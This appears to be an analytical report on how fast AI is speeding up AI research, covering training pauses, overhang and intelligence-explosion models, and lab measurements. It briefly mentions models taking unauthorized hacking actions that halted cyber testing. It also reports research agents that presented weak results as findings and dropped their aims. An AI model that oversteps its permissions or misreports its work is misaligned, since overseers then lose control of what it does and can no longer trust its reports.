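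Anthropic had resumed outside testing by 31 August, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Most RL had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual check or a better monitoring system, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). The last two rows of the table may describe the same delay. For the first of these, UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month* cites the company's filing for a public share sale, in which Anthropic said it wanted better protection against theft of its models. For the second, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the delay was to make sure the model met safety standards.

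Neither company announced cuts to its chip purchases. In the third quarter, when most of the pauses happened, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft increased their capex by 22% from the previous quarter. The computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped that quarter doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

Research slowed more than the supply of chips did. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security. OpenAI's monitoring system also adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers, so the same chips do about a sixth less of that work.

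The lost time was short relative to the trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, losing 11 days means missing 5% growth, and losing six weeks means missing 20%. Published estimates of training compute are often uncertain by more than that, so outsiders would be unlikely to see any of these pauses in a chart.

### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

Many critics of pausing AI training argue that a pause only stores up progress, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas in the meantime. They expect developers to use all of these at once when training restarts. This unused potential is called an overhang.

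A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, turns this into a simple model. Capability is the sum of the logarithms of money, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and a fast takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If a pause has held back software, the world reaches that level later, with more money, better chips and many easy software improvements still to be found. Capable AI systems then find these very quickly. In the model, speeding up investment has much the same effect as holding back software. Tripling the rate of investment growth before takeoff raises the top speed of progress from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year.

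The post calls those numbers illustrative, and several of its settings are arbitrary. Most of the increase also depends on assuming that a larger training cluster can later run more copies of the finished AI as researchers. Without that assumption, the top speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. One commenter objects that the model treats headroom as fixed, when chip production keeps adding to it, even during a pause.

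A six-month example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the largest run normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms double in efficiency, so effective compute grows eightfold a year, or 2.8-fold in six months. The world's chips triple each year, and the run's share of them rises enough to make up the difference. Developers then agree not to exceed the current record for six months. The jump when they restart depends on what else went on in the meantime:

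| During the six months | Jump in effective compute at restart | Behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both advance as usual | ×2.8 | 0 months |
| Chips advance, algorithms don't | ×2.0 | 2 months |
| Half the usual new chips, no better algorithms | ×1.6 | 3.4 months |
| No new chips, no better algorithms | ×1.2 | 5.2 months |

Even in the top row, developers only catch up to where they would have been, so AI Impacts' measure would show no discontinuity. But people who have to adapt to the new system still face a sudden jump, because six months of progress arrive at once.

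The top row is also the least realistic. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a pause that covers experiments slows algorithmic progress as well. Computation also can't be saved up, so the work a chip could have done during six idle months is lost.

A pause in training may also reduce the supply of new chips, because companies would have less use for them. The size of the drop depends on how long the pause lasts and how much warning people get. A surprise pause of a few weeks changes almost nothing, since buyers have already signed their contracts and TSMC has ordered its machines. If governments announced a pause of several years, TSMC would have little reason to finish new fabs for customers who couldn't use the output for training. Demand for running existing models would sustain some orders, but the overhang would be much smaller than the old trend in chip production implies.

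A pause by one company creates less of a jump at the frontier, because its rivals keep going. When OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September, any overhang was OpenAI's own, and using it would mostly have meant catching up with its rivals. The frontier would jump after a restart only if all the developers had stopped together.

The people who call the pause can also decide how it ends. If they limited growth in the largest run to 50% every three months in the example above, developers would need about five months to make full use of a doubling in available compute. That would prevent the sudden jump, but only if every developer kept to the limit despite having enough chips for larger runs.

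## Could AI research labour grow faster than money and chips?

The inputs covered so far grow only as fast as people can raise money, make chips and put up buildings. Human research staff also grow slowly, because a laboratory has to find people, hire them and teach them the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that total staff at leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. That is very fast for a workforce, but AI research labour, the research work that AI systems do, could grow much faster. A company can copy a trained system as many times as its chips allow:

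number of AI workers = computing power set aside for them ÷ computing power each one needs

If the computing power set aside for AI workers triples in a year and the amount each one needs falls to a third, their number grows ninefold. Neither change would be unusual. The world's compute stock has been growing about threefold a year, and OpenAI's about fourfold. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate that the computation needed to run a model of given ability halves roughly every six months, which cuts it to about a quarter in a year. A laboratory whose compute grew as fast as OpenAI's could then run about 16 times as many AI workers each year as the year before.

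Those workers would be no more capable than last year's. In practice, developers put much of the gain into better models instead of more copies of old ones, so the number of workers grows more slowly and each does more.

The amount of research labour AI could supply at first is uncertain by a factor of thousands. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But the earliest AI that can do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought. At that speed, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

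The price of computing doesn't look like a serious obstacle. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated that renting chips to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour. This assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, though he wasn't sure how meaningful that assumption is. With an H100 renting for $2 an hour and running at 40% of its top speed, the cost would now be about $5 an hour.

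A laboratory can also increase its AI labour without buying anything, by moving chips from serving customers to research. This should take days rather than months, because copies of a finished model can run on chips in any building, whereas a large training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips. The public evidence, however, shows a slower shift. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" (models writing code for OpenAI's own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a doubling every 27 days. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could grow 100-fold again only if it started at 0.01% or less.

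### What partial automation adds

AI systems can do parts of AI research long before they can do all of it. Suppose a project consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill a fraction f of the researchers' time. If the AI's work is free and instant, the researchers can spend all their time on the remaining 1 − f, and they finish projects 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

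| Fraction automated | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research | ×1.25 | ×1.67 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×100 |

Going from 20% to 30% automation makes research only 14% faster, but going from 80% to 90% doubles its speed. If automation spreads at a steady pace, research would therefore speed up sharply towards the end, even without a jump in what AI can do.

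In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed how large this speed-up would be when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy. He expected AI research to go about 1.3 times as fast if AI has also automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in that research, and about 1.8 times as fast if it has automated 40%. Both guesses are a little above the formula's 1.25 and 1.67. He didn't derive them in that post, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a laboratory can do far more of a task once it is automated, for example by testing every small change to its code. In his simulations, automation shortened the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

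The formula can also overstate the speed-up. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the speed-up in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The formula uses only the share and assumes AI is infinitely productive. If AI did its 40% of the tasks ten times as fast as people, and the researchers had to wait for the results, the speed-up would be 1.56 instead of 1.67.

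Automation also depends on how good AI already is. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of the technology halves that share, the automated fraction rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%, and the formula's speed-up doubles each time.

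### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

At full automation, the formula gives an infinite speed-up, which only means that the amount of AI labour, rather than people, now limits the pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and this larger workforce builds better AI systems. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

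Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes four researchers 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. Taken literally, this would make the software infinitely good after eight months, but physical limits would stop it long before then.

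The general version uses A for the level of software, meaning the efficiency of the algorithms, and E for research effort:

yearly growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI workers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if r = λ/β is above 1. Such accelerating progress without any new chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

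If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each time the software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6 = 1.52, and the harder problems divide it by 2^0.5 = 1.41. Growth is 7% faster overall, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

That is a slow explosion. If the first doubling in software efficiency takes a month, the first ten take 7.5 months instead of ten, and the time per doubling has only halved by then. The software is about a thousand times as efficient after those 7.5 months, compared with about 180 times without acceleration.

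The starting speed matters more at first. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they roughly guess that full automation could cut this to one or two months, because so many AI researchers would start work at once. Assuming λ = 1, as their calculations do, software that first doubles in a month would improve about 30-fold in the first year even with r at 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

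### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. When software grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, so r is the number of times software doubles divided by the number of times research effort doubles over the same period. If software doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson rely on estimates that Epoch AI made for several fields:

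| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They give the most weight to computer vision because it is the field closest to today's leading AI. Epoch AI measured research effort there by counting the people who wrote papers on both vision and deep learning. Preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high.

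Values above 1 in most of these fields are weaker evidence for an explosion than they look, because the data come from years when chips were getting cheaper and more plentiful. Some of the progress probably came from the extra experiments those chips made possible. Researchers could also pick the easy improvements each time computing reached a new scale, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed number of chips. After allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long.

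Cunningham and colleagues use newer data and get r of about 1. They take software to be improving threefold a year and research effort to be growing threefold a year, with effort including compute for experiments as well as staff. Landing exactly on the dividing line is partly an accident of rounding. They list other estimates of software progress, and dividing each by the same growth in effort gives very different answers:

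| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| ×1.5 (text prediction, small models) | 0.4 |
| ×2.5 (text prediction, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| ×3 (text prediction, the estimate they use) | 1.0 |
| ×3.5 (all parts of training) | 1.1 |
| ×10 (all parts of training, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

The growth in effort is uncertain too, because the laboratories don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour.

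Acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to raise the productivity of AI research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to the score. With r at 1, progress accelerates by itself if those 7 points also triple research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so 7 points would nearly double productivity.

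Their model offers another way to interpret the 15%. If laboratories divide their research budgets sensibly, the share they spend on AI labour shows how much that labour matters. An estimate based on a 2023 study implies that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. At the upper figure, AI labour would have to take about half of all research spending before progress sustained its own acceleration, and at the lower figure even all of the spending would fall slightly short. The 2023 study predates most of today's methods, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that AI labour has to become a very large part of the budget first.

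### Do experiments set the pace?

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that a fixed supply of chips could hold back research, and Eth and Davidson adjust for this. AI researchers learn what works by training and testing models, which takes compute. A laboratory with a million brilliant AI workers but no extra chips might be unable to test most of their ideas.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights, and with both inputs starting at 1, it is:

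speed of research = (½ × experiments^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the worse the substitution. At ρ = −1, with experiments fixed at 1, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1 + 1/labour). Twice the labour makes research 1.33 times as fast, ten times the labour makes it 1.82 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double its speed. The limit is higher if substitution is easier:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
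|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | ×1.8 | ×2.0 | ×2 |
| −0.5 | ×2.3 | ×3.8 | ×4 |
| −0.2 | ×2.8 | ×10 | ×32 |
| 0 | ×3.2 | ×32 | no limit |

Epoch AI used this reasoning against a software explosion. It cited a study of American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that bottlenecks this strong would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In response, Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a ρ of −0.4 limits research to about six times today's speed. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

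The table helps explain why early evidence can't easily settle the dispute. Depending on ρ, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of 1.8 to 3.2, while a thousand times the labour gives 2 to 32.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute can substitute for labour in AI research. They collected wages, staff numbers, computing prices and research compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use a lot more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, compute can probably replace people. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this. The two inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

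Their main version counts raw compute and gives σ = 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. The alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments.

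The opposite answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests they were replacing labour with compute. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers can't do without those experiments.

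In Whitfill and Wu's model, with σ above 1, an explosion needs only r above 1. With σ below 1, it happens only if improvements get easier to find as the software gets better, which they consider fairly implausible. Whether an explosion can happen therefore depends largely on which of the two versions is right, and the data can't show that. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, the result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

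They report similar results when they vary their methods, but calculating the price of compute differently lowers the main estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the dividing line. Even the more optimistic version is therefore less secure than it looks.

In the intermediate case, σ = 1, labour and compute are neither good substitutes nor strict bottlenecks, and r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. Whitfill, replying to comments on the work, cites a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share is then 41%, so r would have to be above 2.4, which is higher than any of the values calculated above from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research compute, given earlier, is several times that $1 billion, which would make labour's share smaller and the required r higher.

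### Can experiments get cheaper too?

Davidson's best reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level, and twice as many AI workers, on the same chips. Since both inputs double, the formula gives twice the research speed whatever the value of ρ. The condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

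A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't make more of these possible because developers use the same improvements to make their largest models more capable. Davidson thinks the past decade counts against this argument. Algorithms kept improving even though the world's chips could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI compute. The world's chips could have done about 1,250 GPT-4-sized training runs a year when GPT-4 was released, but only about 200 Grok 4-sized runs a year when Grok 4 was released.

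This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends entirely on frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because the number of researchers and smaller experiments grew enormously over the same years and may have made up for the shortage. Small experiments can be informative. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, though it isn't clear that every new idea scales so predictably.

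Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. On the effect of better researchers, he cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of an average one.

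He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. He bases that on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early. Someone who expects less from such help can accept a low limit on the speed-up, a position he concedes is worth exploring.

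Training time is a separate constraint. If each generation of AI has to train for months before it can improve on the last, extra AI workers spend much of that time waiting. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, would let them train a system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They expect this constraint to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

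### A step in research effort, a change of slope in software

Research effort can jump because a laboratory can move chips to AI workers within days, and a new model can automate many more tasks than the one before it. If a new model raised the fraction of tasks automated from 80% to 90%, then under the simple formula research would go twice as fast from the day researchers started using it.

The software those researchers improve doesn't jump with them. Its level is the sum of everything found so far, so a step in effort makes it grow faster from then on. Suppose people still set the pace of research and software triples every year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 as before. Effort then doubles overnight and afterwards goes on growing at its old rate:

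| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in software that year | ×4.5 | ×3.7 | ×3.3 | ×3 |
| Level compared with the old trend | ×1.5 | ×1.8 | ×2.0 | ×2.3 |

The faster growth fades as the easier improvements run out. Doubling research effort in a day eventually puts software about nine months ahead of trend, a lead that takes several years to build.

A lasting change in software's growth rate requires a feedback loop in which better software adds to the AI labour that improves it. In the intermediate case, labour has OpenAI's 41% share, r is 1, and chips triple every year. As long as human staff also triple every year, software does too. After full automation, AI labour grows with both chips and software. Each extra 1% of software growth then adds 0.41% to the growth of research effort, which adds another 0.41% to software growth, and so on. These additions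 sum to a factor of 1/(1 − 0.41) = 1.7, so software growth settles at 3^1.7, or about 6.5-fold a year. If better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI workers, software growth would keep accelerating.

Theory therefore predicts a change of slope in most cases. Whether the slope then stays constant, falls back or keeps getting steeper depends on r and the bottlenecks. Software efficiency can still rise in something close to a step if AI is good at only part of the work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If two necessary processes each take half the compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving from that source. Users can also see a jump when months of algorithmic improvements reach them in a single new model.

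A full explosion would be far larger. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new chips, even with compute bottlenecks. Software efficiency that triples every year would take more than ten years to grow that much. The explosion might not last, because substituting AI labour for experiments could get harder as the labour outgrows the supply of experiments. Whitfill suggests that progress could explode for a while and then fizzle once σ falls below 1, which would look like a step rather than a lasting change of slope.

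## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

Anthropic is the only leading laboratory whose research pace outsiders have studied closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speedup. Anthropic has kept most of the evidence for this estimate secret. Nearly all the other figures come from the laboratories themselves. They can most easily count activity, such as the code AI writes and the hours it runs, but activity has grown much faster than progress.

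### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so the remainder includes both code that other programs generated and code that people wrote.

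Engineers also merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate had stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the code merged in the second quarter of 2026, its part alone was 6.4 times what an engineer produced in 2024, so more than five-sixths of it was code that people working at their old pace would not have written.

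Code that nobody would have written without AI can be useful, but it doesn't save anyone time. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more generally that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

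In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it produces. Before June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by usage, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown a lot too, so the increase can't all be credited to AI.

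### What it means for Claude to "lead" a quarter of the research

Anthropic's other headline figure comes from an index it introduced in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, meaning it can do most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

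Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each one every month, using Slack messages and other internal records. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, gives the monthly results:

| 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that Claude leads | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above by August, and none was at level 5. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against ratings by its own employees. The two matched in 59% of cases and differed by more than one level in only 3%. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the levels are hard to tell apart. Even one-level errors could change the 26% figure, because it depends entirely on which tasks count as level 4 and which as level 3.

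A share like this can jump while output hardly changes. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that each need four hours of human time when AI collaborates and three hours when AI leads. If AI goes from leading none of them to leading 26, the total falls from 400 hours to 374, and the work goes 7% faster. If a task that AI leads needs only one hour, the work goes 24% faster. In both cases the share rises from 0 to 26%. The quadrupling from April to May could therefore mean that Claude became far more useful, or that a small improvement was enough for AI to start leading many tasks at once.

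Research could also go twice as fast while the index stayed the same. This would happen if AI cut the time for every collaborative task from four hours to two but didn't take the lead in any of them.

### What AI can finish by itself

Tests that give successive models the same task avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

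The 52-fold speedup doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The task also suits AI unusually well, since the model can time each attempt, keep what works and try again.

Claude did well on a larger project of the same type. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

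OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is substantial. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. (An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.) High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

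### Research without a score

Most research has no score that an agent can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of research, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

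The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1. The agents proposed directions much like the original researchers', but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

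The agents had evidence that something was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance, even after dozens of revisions. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the two questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues used models that were already behind the best ones by autumn, so the result is weak evidence of what the newest ones can do. But METR, which had access to results from Anthropic's unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers, reached a compatible conclusion in October. According to Globaia, METR found that AI couldn't yet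 make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models only what had happened up to then. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which of their decisions are mistakes, so a model that corrected those but also overruled good decisions could easily do more harm than good.

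### How much faster people work

People still do most AI research, with AI's help, so the time AI saves them matters more at present than what it can do alone. METR ran the best-known experiment on these time savings in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

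The tools have changed too much since then for the 19% to describe current work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data, in which programmers from the first trial appeared to be somewhat faster with AI. But the experiment had become hard to run because many programmers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most.

The first trial's more lasting lesson is that people judge their own speed poorly, which matters because Anthropic's most dramatic figures come from asking staff. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, double what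 staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because people had given them with little effort in informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had earlier raised similar complaints about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it found provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the research itself.

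In a note that METR published, Thomas Kwa of METR argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone more than double what individual Anthropic researchers can do.

Even if we had a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up individual researchers, we wouldn't know how much it speeds up the whole company. Suppose researchers are 12 times as fast at the tasks where they use AI, and those tasks used to take up 45% of the time needed to make progress. If the other 55% goes no faster, because it consists of training runs, waiting for results and decisions that only people can make, the company speeds up by a factor of 1.7. At Anthropic, Claude already produces code so quickly that human review has become one such bottleneck.

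### METR's estimate of the overall pace

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast.

Unreleased models matter a great deal to this result. METR could include three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, while the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which used fewer of the newest models, gave a lower figure. Adding other laboratories' models lowers it further:

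| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 | ×1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | ×1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other laboratories' models added | ×1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about ×2 (plausibly 1.3–3) |

METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies' earlier models may have been better adapted to these benchmarks than to other work, which would make their old scores too high and the later improvement look too small.

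Another source of doubt is that the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check. AI has improved fastest on these, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

If the twofold estimate is right, research has sped up by more than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency triples each year and that each tripling adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's index. Better software would then account for 7 of the original 15 points a year, leaving 8 for growth in compute and everything else. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If the other factors still add 8 points, better software must now add 21 of the 29, three times as much as before. This calculation is rough because Anthropic's index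 may not have quite the same scale as Epoch AI's.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but calls this a very uncertain guess. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, took this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. It seems to have split a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for the other causes.

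When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in the spring, it explained the start of the acceleration differently, attributing the upward bend in its scores to advances by human researchers (see *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). The two explanations are compatible. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's part has grown since. A model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so the index can only show AI's contribution months after the work was done.

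### How much of this can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much."

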